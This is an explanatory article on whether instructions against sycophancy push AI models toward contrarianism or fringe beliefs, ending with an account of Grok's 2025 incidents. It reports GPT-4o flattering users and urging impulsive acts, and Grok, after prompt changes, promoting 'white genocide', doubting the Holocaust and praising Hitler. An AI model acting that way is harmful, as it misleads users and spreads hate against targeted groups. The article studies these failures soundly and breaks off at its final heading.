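# When instructions against sycophancy make AI models contrarian or conspiratorial

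## What these instructions ask of a model, and how they can overshoot

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user against the evidence or its own better answer. Language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. In 2025, the developers of these chatbots, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each gave their models written instructions relevant to the problem. These included instructions not to flatter, to examine users' claims critically, to treat the media as biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect conclusions. The question is whether such instructions, or training with the same aim, also make models disagree by reflex and endorse claims with little evidence.

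### Why developers try to reduce sycophancy

The best-known case of sycophancy began in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety concern because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

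Much of the difficulty is that users liked the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than human respondents did, even when the user mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments from the same paper, 1,604 participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. When participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) could choose, most picked a sycophantic model over more balanced ones for the ease of the conversation and the feeling of being understood, rather than for the quality of the advice.

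Sycophancy can also distort people's beliefs even when everything the model says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the mechanism mathematically. Suppose a user holds a hypothesis h* and asks for examples that bear on it. An honest source would draw examples d from the true process, p(d | true process), while a sycophantic model draws them as if the user's hypothesis were true, p(d | h*). The examples then keep fitting the hypothesis, and a rational user who takes them for a fair sample grows more certain without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people who worked with an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds, though the average rise was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

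Agreement is not a fault in itself, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined records of which answers people prefer and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Researchers who study how models respond to objections similarly distinguish "regressive" sycophancy, in which the model gives up a correct answer under pressure, from "progressive" sycophancy, which is hardly an error because the model gives up a wrong one.

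### System prompts and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can retrain it or give it instructions in a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to govern how the model behaves in it. Unlike retraining, a system prompt leaves the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) unchanged. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page of the company's prompts for its Claude models, lists providing the current date and encouraging particular behaviours as typical uses. These prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the programming interface that other software uses to reach the same models, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other. A prompt's influence can also fade, and Anthropic warns that Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation.

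Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. It takes longer to do and to undo than a change to the system prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the older model. The new line in the prompt was "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", which OpenAI later confirmed was a temporary workaround (Willison 2025, a software developer's weblog).

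A prompt of this kind works against tendencies the model acquired in training, and recent studies trace them to several stages. Developers usually pre-train a "base" model on a vast body of text, then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on human preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three openly documented model families at every stage. They found that after supervised fine-tuning the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, the stage many researchers had blamed.

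*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports two distinct behaviours that are both called sycophancy. Deference to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", was present in every base model tested. Capitulation, which means dropping an answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model with later training. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested, however, gave up correct answers quite readily. Different objections may account for much of this discrepancy. Yang and colleagues' objections escalated from plain contradiction to arguments with citations, while the objection in Yao and colleagues' test offered neither a reason nor an alternative. If the two behaviours do have separate origins, a one-sentence instruction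 against flattery may well reduce one and leave the other.

### Three different instructions

Public discussion tends to run together three instructions that have different targets.

Some instructions are meant to make the model resist the person it is talking to. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, says that Claude "critically evaluates any theories, claims, and ideas presented to it rather than automatically agreeing".

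**Distrust the media or the authorities.** In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. This instruction applies to a class of sources, which the user may never have mentioned.

**Do not avoid politically incorrect claims.** The same update told Grok not to shy away from such claims. According to Fortune (2025), xAI required that the claims be substantiated. The update came shortly before Grok posted hate speech that month. This instruction concerns what the answer says, regardless of who holds the view or where it comes from.

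The wordings also differ in how much they leave to the evidence. Anthropic asked Claude to point out flaws in claims that are dubious, incorrect or unverifiable, which requires Claude to assess the claim first. xAI's instruction on political incorrectness also requires that claims be supported. Under its instruction on the media, the model decides only whether a viewpoint is "subjective" and, if so, assumes it is biased. On paper, that makes this instruction the riskiest of the three. Only experiments can show whether models follow such conditions.

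### Three ways to overshoot

A developer presumably wants calibrated independence, in which the model disagrees with the user or with widely held views as often and as confidently as the evidence warrants. Contrarianism, the opposite failing to sycophancy, is disagreeing with a view because it is widely held or because the user holds it, whatever the evidence. It can appear in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

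The mildest overshoot is over-correction, in which a model rejects a user's true statement or valid evidence as a side effect of measures against sycophancy. For example, a model might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and insist on it after the user replies that it is Canberra. In its prompt for Opus 4.1, Anthropic asks Claude to think an issue through before accepting a correction, "since users sometimes make errors themselves". This is sound advice as long as Claude can still conclude that the user is right.

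To detect over-correction, a tester has to count how often a model gives in to false objections and how often it gives in to true ones. Suppose a model gives in to 60 of every 100 false objections and 90 of every 100 true ones. A good remedy would lower the first number without changing the second. Lowering both only makes the model stubborn. Many sycophancy tests would miss the difference. Yang and colleagues, who aimed to trace where sycophancy comes from, concentrate on false objections. They also use an older test in which the user states an opinion, the model chooses between two positions, and the score is the share of answers that match the user's view. A model that contradicted every user would score zero on this test and so appear completely free of sycophancy.

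A model overshoots more seriously when it rejects a well-supported consensus claim, meaning one that the evidence supports well and that most qualified people or institutions in the field accept. For instance, a model instructed to distrust official sources might deny that human activity is warming the climate. Consensus claims are sometimes false, and a model that doubts one because of strong contrary evidence is not being contrarian.

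The third way is to endorse a particular fringe claim, one that contradicts a consensus claim and has little evidence behind it, such as the claim that climatologists invented global warming to make money. This goes further than rejecting an official account, because someone who doubts the account may simply suspend judgement, and doubt alone does not pick out one rival account from the many available. Some people still move from blanket distrust to specific beliefs, and even to beliefs that contradict each other, held together by a commitment to disbelieving the official version. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025), a collection of conspiracy texts labelled by style of reasoning, gives the example of believing both that someone murdered Princess Diana and that she faked her own death.

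Opposing the user is therefore independent of opposing the consensus. A model that contradicts a user who believes NASA faked the moon landings disagrees with the user but agrees with the consensus.

| | The model agrees with the user | The model contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user says astronauts landed on the moon | Sides with the consensus | Rejects the consensus |
| The user says NASA faked the landings | Rejects the consensus, out of sycophancy | Sides with the consensus |

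The effect of an instruction to resist users thus depends on who the users are and on whether the model can tell which of them are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 users believe the moon landings were a hoax. A model that agrees with everybody denies the landings 10 times. If an instruction makes it contradict a fifth of its users at random, it corrects 2 of the 10 believers but also contradicts 18 of the other 90, and the denials rise from 10 to 26. In general, if a share q of users hold the fringe claim and the model contradicts a share δ of all users at random, the share of denials becomes q + δ(1 − 2q), which is an increase whenever fewer than half the users hold the claim. Contradicting only the mistaken users would reduce the denials. Real models do not choose whom to contradict at random, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why accuracy cannot be inferred from a fall in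 sycophancy alone.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

Many of the fringe claims at issue are conspiracy theories, and scholars disagree about what that term means. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, defines it neutrally, as an explanation that involves two or more people acting in secret towards some end. Some such explanations are true. Dentith's examples include the prearranged verdicts of the Moscow show trials in the 1930s, the US Atomic Energy Commission's concealment of the harm from radioactive fallout in the 1950s, and the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. On this view, which philosophers call particularism, each theory should be judged on the evidence for and against it, and habitually dismissing all conspiracy theories helps real conspirators escape notice.

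Generalists reply that conspiracy theories deserve some suspicion as a class, before anyone examines the evidence for a particular one. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, objects that the neutral definition is too broad. It counts the standard account of the September 11 attacks as a conspiracy theory, because Al Qaeda plotted them in secret, but hardly anyone uses the term that way. Harris also doesn't define conspiracy theories as false, because people applied the label to the claim that the US National Security Agency was collecting data on American citizens on a large scale, which proved correct. Harris proposes instead that a conspiracy theory alleges a conspiracy and conflicts with the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning people whose credentials and positions mark them as experts. Such a theory can be true, because experts can be wrong, but Harris argues that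 the poor track record of these theories justifies a scepticism that good evidence can still overturn. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends a similarly moderate generalism.

Part of this dispute is about words. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that either side can win trivially by choosing its definition, and Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the dispute has so far been merely verbal. They try to make it substantive by analyzing the ordinary concept of a conspiracy theory as a theory undermined by the testimony of people better placed to know. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* (2025) raises a difficulty for any such approach, because opposing an official account is irrational only if that account really is better supported, and people can fake the appearance of officialdom well enough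 to mislead experts.

In practice the camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Dentith accepts that certain features of a theory justify limited suspicion, such as persisting for years without gaining evidence, repeating an older story that investigators have discredited, or requiring silence from people who would profit by talking. These features help a busy person decide what to look into first, but they do not show that the theory is false. For example, many journalists probably took the early Watergate reporting for a conspiracy theory with little evidence. In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith (2023) therefore treats the generalists' criticisms as useful guidelines for assessing particular theories.

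The neutral definition is safer for judging language models, with "fringe claim" as a separate term for claims the evidence doesn't support. A model that says Iran-Contra happened is correctly affirming a claim that is both about a conspiracy and the consensus view. A model that dismissed every allegation of a secret plot would get that case wrong, even if it correctly rejected claims that the moon landings were faked. A claim's status can also change, as it did for the one about the National Security Agency, so a fair test has to judge a model's answer by the evidence available when its training data ended, or by any newer evidence the model could look up.

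## Why an instruction to doubt might produce belief in fringe claims

A model that has become more doubtful should doubt fringe claims too. The claim that NASA faked the moon landings has far less evidence behind it than the claim that astronauts landed, so a general rise in doubt alone would not make a model believe the landings were faked. The model might discount only the sources that say the landings were real, or the wording of the instruction might lead it to write in the character of someone who believes they were faked. These possibilities would produce different behaviour, so experiments can distinguish them if they record more than how often the model disagrees.

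### A stricter threshold for every claim

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, describes what a general rise in doubt would do. It assumes that every claim has some amount of apparent support in the eyes of whoever judges it. True claims tend to have more than false ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, apparent support follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each group, centred on +d′/2 for true claims and −d′/2 for false ones. The distance between the centres, d′, measures discrimination. The judge accepts a claim whose apparent support exceeds a threshold, c, which is zero when it lies midway between the two curves and positive when it is stricter. This gives

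- share of true claims accepted = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of false claims accepted = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A model with d′ = 2 and c = 0 accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones. If an instruction to be more sceptical raises c to 0.5 without changing d′, the model accepts 69% of true claims and 7% of false ones. Uniform doubt therefore reduces the endorsement of fringe claims, but it also makes the model accept fewer true claims. This loss is large when most claims are true. Out of 900 true and 100 false claims, the model with the stricter threshold accepts about 9 fewer false claims and about 135 fewer true ones.

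Endorsement of fringe claims rises only if the instruction also damages discrimination. If d′ falls to 1 while c stays at 0.5, the model accepts 16% of false claims, the same share as before the instruction, and only 50% of true ones. If d′ fell any further with c unchanged, the model would accept more false claims than it did before the instruction. A tester can calculate d′ and c from the acceptance rates for true claims (H) and false claims (F), because d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z is the inverse of Φ.

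The answer format can also make doubt look like belief in a fringe claim. If the only options are "true" and "false", a very skeptical model will answer "false" to "Astronauts landed on the moon", and the tester will record it as believing the landing was a hoax. A third option, such as "not established", lets the tester distinguish doubt from belief.

### What general doubt does to people

Most of the human evidence comes from efforts to fight misinformation. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In each country, six groups saw mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and a seventh was the control. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two invented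 statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

In the United States, fact-checks that named the person or outlet behind a false claim reduced belief in the invented statements by 0.35 and belief in the true ones by 0.11. News coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation reduced belief in true statements almost as much as belief in invented ones, by 0.13 and 0.14. The pattern in Poland was similar but the benefits were smaller, and none of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. All the effects had disappeared when the American participants were surveyed again a week later. Most of the interventions did not change people's trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions, which fits a stricter threshold for believing any claim better than a new distrust of particular sources.

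Hoes and colleagues also compared the average ratings of true and false statements. Among Americans, only the fact-checks widened the gap between them. This gap is an unreliable measure of discrimination because a change of threshold can widen it on its own. Suppose people with d′ = 2 start out lenient, at c = −0.5, and accept 93% of true claims and 31% of false ones. If they move to c = 0, they accept 84% and 16%. The gap grows from 62 to 68 percentage points, although they are no better at telling true claims from false ones.

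In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) suspected that this problem had misled researchers studying two popular browser games. In *Bad News*, the player acts as a fake-news producer and gathers followers with techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. Both aim to "inoculate" players by exposing them to weak forms of these tricks. The original studies had mostly compared average ratings of news items before and after play, and concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

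The reanalysis covered five papers and measured how well people told true items from false ones, regardless of how much support they required before calling an item true. This ability improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 in control groups, most of whom played Tetris, but the difference was not significant. The tendency to call everything false rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out two possible causes of this tendency. Players may have demanded more support before accepting an item, or every item may have looked less true to them, and both would lead to the same answers.

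Other laboratories have obtained broadly similar results. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, by Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), four student teams repeated one of the original studies with a total of 353 participants and more true items. Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. An earlier study of 1,002 participants in India had found a gain in discrimination, but all of its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discrimination or bias.

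Proponents of inoculation have since replied with a larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more sceptical. As Stafford observes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, those experiments all come from one extended research group, so pooling them would not remove any flaw they share. A preprint with a different selection of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found instead that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more sceptical but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without changing how sceptical they were.

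Some of the scepticism may come from how researchers build their tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, raises this possibility, since people could learn to answer "false" from a test made up mostly of false items. Graham and colleagues used three false tweets for every true one, but their Tetris players saw the same mixture and became only slightly stricter. Hoes and colleagues used more true statements than false. The mixture of items is therefore unlikely to explain all of the scepticism.

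It is still unclear whether the games also sharpen judgement. More relevant here, general warnings tended to lower belief in truths as well as falsehoods, as the theory predicts for a stricter threshold. People were not especially gullible to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

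Language models can become stricter in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of its checks, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The models could always see the evidence that exposed the error, and the share of errors caught never fell below 99% across the five models. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models in the test barely changed.

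A developer can't assume, though, that a given change affects only the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three small open models to test temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Temperature changed measured discrimination as well as the threshold, although it should have shifted only the threshold. Cacioli attributes this to temperature's effect on the answers themselves. A system prompt also changes the answers, so it may change measured discrimination too.

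### Doubt aimed at one kind of source

An instruction such as xAI's, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, does not ask for uniform doubt. It lowers the weight of one side's testimony and leaves the other side's alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this can make. In odds form it reads

final odds = prior odds × (strength of the evidence for the claim) ÷ (strength of the evidence against it).

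Suppose a model starts by assigning a fringe claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads a post supporting the claim, which it treats as three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. It also reads a denial in the mainstream press, which it treats as r times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. The final odds are then 3 to 4r, so with the other numbers fixed, they depend only on r.

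| How the model treats the denial | r | Probability of the claim | The same without the supporting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong evidence against the claim | 20 | 4% | 1% |
| As uninformative | 1 | 43% | 20% |
| As a sign of a cover-up | 0.5 | 60% | 33% |

In every row, the model has the same threshold and treats the fringe post the same way. Merely ignoring the press raises the claim's probability from 4% to 43%. That is still short of belief, and an honest model would say it did not know. For the probability to pass 50% on these numbers, r has to fall below 0.75, which means the model treats a denial as mild evidence that the claim is true.

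Calling a source biased justifies the middle row at most. If an outlet would deny a claim whether or not it was true, its denial isn't evidence either way. The bottom row would be justified only if the outlet denied true claims more often than false ones, and very few news organisations are that reliably wrong. A model that goes from "the media are biased" to "the media deny it, so there must be something in it" has gone beyond its instruction. Conspiracy theories use similar reasoning when they treat an official denial as part of the plot.

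The last column of the table shows why the fringe material matters. Doubt alone does not determine which rival account a model will believe, so the specific claim has to come from elsewhere, such as a user's message, a search result or the model's training data. Repetition increases the risk. If a second post copies the first and the model counts it as new evidence, the probability in the middle row rises from 43% to 69%. A chatbot that searches social media while discounting newspapers would be very prone to this error.

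Doubting every source equally would be safer, though not harmless. If the model gave no weight to either the post or the denial, its estimate would stay at the prior of 20%, five times the probability it reached when it gave weight to both. Good evidence against a fringe claim often comes from institutions, and a model that discounts institutions loses that evidence even if it also discounts their critics.

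Among the interventions that Hoes and colleagues tested, tips for spotting bias in the news are the closest human comparison to an instruction to doubt. The tips reduced belief in true statements by 0.16 in Poland and by 0.10 in the United States, though the US result was borderline significant. They did not significantly reduce belief in false statements in either country. The comparison is loose because the tips also taught people to recognise balanced reporting, and participants saw no fringe testimony that could replace the true beliefs that had weakened.

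### A character inferred from the wording

In both explanations so far, the model judges evidence, but language models also imitate text. Someone who writes "don't believe what the mainstream media tell you" is probably more likely than average to hold other unorthodox views. A model that has learned this pattern might respond to the phrase by writing as such a person would, regardless of what the instruction literally asked for.

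Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the general idea on Anthropic's research blog. During pre-training a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The post compares models to actors or authors with a large repertoire. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on how models take on personas, puts the idea as a formula. In simplified form,

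P(answer | context, prompt) = Σ P(persona | context, prompt) × P(answer | context, persona),

with the sum running over all the personas the model could adopt. The prompt affects the answer by changing how much weight each persona gets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conspiratorial persona has a default weight of 1% and accepts a given fringe claim 80% of the time, while the ordinary Assistant accepts it 5% of the time. The model would then accept the claim about 6% of the time. If an instruction's wording is eleven times as common among conspiratorial writers as among others, Bayes' rule raises the conspiratorial persona's weight to 10%. The model's acceptance rate would rise to 12.5%, even though it has received no new evidence about the claim and has not lowered its trust in any source.

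A persona also comes with a set of opinions, so an instruction about political reporting could change the model's tone and what it says about vaccines or the moon. Distrust of one kind of source would not affect topics where that source supplies none of the evidence. Unlike a stricter threshold, a persona should leave most ordinary facts intact, since conspiracy theorists also know the capital of France.

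There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. *The Persona Selection Model* offers only a mental model that its authors have found useful. Much of the research on eliciting personas also concerns prompts that openly ask for one. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), for example, observes that a persona can be nearly absent under the default prompt and still appear strongly when a prompt requests it. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't request a persona, so the model would have to infer one from style alone, despite training designed to keep it in the role of the Assistant. Researchers have some means of checking whether this happens, since Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits.

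Persona inference may also explain why a model treats denials as confirmation, since a conspiratorial character would reason that way (with r less than 1). Observing this reasoning in a model would therefore not show which of the two explanations is correct. A better test is to keep the policy fixed and change the voice. For example, "Give news reports no weight unless a primary document supports them" and "Never trust the lying media unless they show you the documents" require nearly the same treatment of evidence. If only the second produces fringe claims, the wording is responsible.

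### Agreement with a user who already holds the view

A model may also endorse a fringe claim because the user believes it. This would be ordinary sycophancy, which the instruction to doubt would not have caused, though it may have failed to prevent it. This explanation is worth taking seriously because Yao and colleagues found deference to a claim in the question in every base model they tested. It is easy to overlook in screenshots of alarming conversations, which often leave out what the user said earlier.

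To rule out the possibility that the model is mirroring its users, an experimenter has to vary the instruction and the user's opinion separately. Some users should state the fringe view, some the consensus view and some neither, each with and without the instruction. A model that mirrors its users will endorse the claim only to those who hold it, whereas one that has taken on a conspiratorial persona should sometimes endorse it to neutral users and even press it on users who disagree.

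A system prompt that calls the media dishonest reveals its developer's opinion, and the model may go along with that opinion just as it would with a user's. In a conversation with a neutral user, this would look much like persona inference. An experimenter could test for this by attributing the opinion to someone else in the prompt, or by stating there that the developer does not share it, and checking whether the model still makes fringe claims.

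The table sets out what each explanation predicts when a developer adds an instruction to doubt and changes nothing else.

| Explanation | Acceptance of fringe claims | Acceptance of well-supported claims | Most telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Falls | Falls on every topic | c rises while d′ stays the same |
| Distrust of one kind of source | Rises, most of all when fringe testimony is at hand | Falls where the distrusted source supplies the evidence | No change on topics where that source supplies no evidence |
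| Persona inference | Rises, even on topics the instruction never mentions | Falls only for claims the persona would reject | A neutral rewording of the same policy removes the effect |
| Mirroring the user | High only with users who hold the fringe view | Low only with users who reject the claim | The answer follows the user's stated opinion, with or without the instruction |

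## The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, the social network that xAI owns, anyone can tag Grok's account in a thread and get a public reply. Grok can search X and the web before it answers. In February, May and July 2025, changes to its instructions led to public scandals. The July incident, in which Grok praised Hitler, does not clearly show that telling a model to distrust the media makes it embrace fringe claims, because xAI had more than one set of instructions in force at the time and many users were deliberately provoking the bot.

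### From February to June

In February, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change after the complaints. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes a former xAI engineer who wondered how anyone could change the prompt without review.

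This line told Grok to exclude sources because of their conclusion, rather than to be sceptical. That left Grok with the evidence for one side and largely determined its answer. Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also fine-tuning the model or adjusting its output in some other way. Grok's prompts are therefore an incomplete record of what xAI did to it.

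Early on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, even when users asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said xAI had probably just put text about South Africa in front of every question. A subtler change to the model's weights would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but thought a botched round of fine-tuning was possible.

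Many of these replies mentioned the theory without endorsing it. In the one about baseball, for instance, Grok said that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. In other replies, Grok claimed that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. If so, it was following an instruction about one topic, and the episode is weak evidence of what a general instruction to doubt does. The same is true of Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, whose system prompt reportedly told it to hold a list of fringe beliefs. Evidence that an instruction to doubt has spilled over has to come from fringe claims that nobody wrote into the prompt.

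One remark from the same week may qualify. On May 15, Grok described the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust as coming from "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder attributes this to the altered prompt, which it says told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" so broadly that Grok applied the instruction to a subject the prompt's author had not had in mind. However, the evidence for that wording is Grok's own description of its prompt, and chatbots' descriptions of their own workings are unreliable. xAI did not clarify whether the Holocaust remark was related to the change.

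The prompt that xAI then published told Grok to distrust the mainstream, but for some weeks Grok still gave mainstream answers, even on politically charged questions. The prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report by The Verge. It also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By May 21, Grok was answering questions about South Africa and the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. In June it told a user, correctly, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016.

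The answer about political violence annoyed Musk, who accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He blamed the foundation model, the large general model that a developer adapts into a chatbot. He wrote that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", in a post quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retraining it on the result. He also asked users to send "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. If xAI trained Grok on such material before July, that training is another possible cause of what followed.

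### Two sets of instructions in July

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 6, xAI added several lines to the published prompt. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, another report by The Verge, gives the wording. When a question called for analysis of current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told Grok to find sources "representing all parties" and to assume, without telling the user, that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. It also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated".

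The lines xAI removed from the prompt may have mattered more than the ones it added. Zvi's newsletter post *No, Grok, No* quotes the prompt tester Wyatt Walls, who noticed that xAI had removed lines urging caution about posts on X and search results. Together, the changes would have made Grok less trusting of newspapers and more trusting of anonymous posts, which favours fringe claims far more than doubting all sources equally does.

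Over the same weekend, users began to complain about partisan answers. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. In another thread, a user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. The user had led Grok to this answer over several questions, and Grok attributed much of the theory to "critics", but it still presented an antisemitic theory as substantiated. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reported these answers on July 6. xAI added the new lines that evening, so Grok must have given the answers before the lines appeared or within hours afterwards.

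On July 8, the replies became much worse. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. It tagged an account with the surname Steinberg, apparently unconnected to the woman, and commented on the name: "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what it meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. When someone asked under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", Grok chose Hitler. It called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day and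 stopped Grok from posting text.

Because the line had gone in on Sunday and come out on Tuesday, many observers took it for the cause. Late on July 11, xAI blamed a different set of instructions. According to the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. They affected how the bot on X interpreted users' posts and were live for 16 hours. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through experiments and "ablations", in which engineers take out one part at a time to see what changes. It named three:

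- one that told Grok to speak bluntly and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct"
- one that told it to work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its reply
- one that told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat information from the original post

The first of these instructions resembles the published line on political incorrectness, but Willison did not find the instruction itself in the history of xAI's published prompts. The deprecated instructions also warned Grok against blindly following mainstream opinion or the media, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI did not name that warning as a cause.

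| | Lines added to the published prompt | Deprecated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| In force | From the evening of July 6; xAI removed the line on political incorrectness on July 8 | From about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, for 16 hours |
| Political incorrectness | Acceptable in claims that are "well substantiated" | No fear of offending "people who are politically correct" |
| The user's post | No instruction to match it | Reflect its tone, context and language |
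| The media | Assume that subjective viewpoints are biased | Do not follow them blindly |
| Did xAI blame it? | No | Yes, three of its lines |

xAI kept changing the prompts for another week. On July 11, it told Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". A revised prompt from around the time of the apology told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from "media and X users" were biased, so that posts on X no longer escaped the suspicion that fell on newspapers. The same prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". On July 15, xAI went back to an earlier version that also allowed them, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the condition "well substantiated" in the prompt that xAI published then.

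### Why Grok praised Hitler

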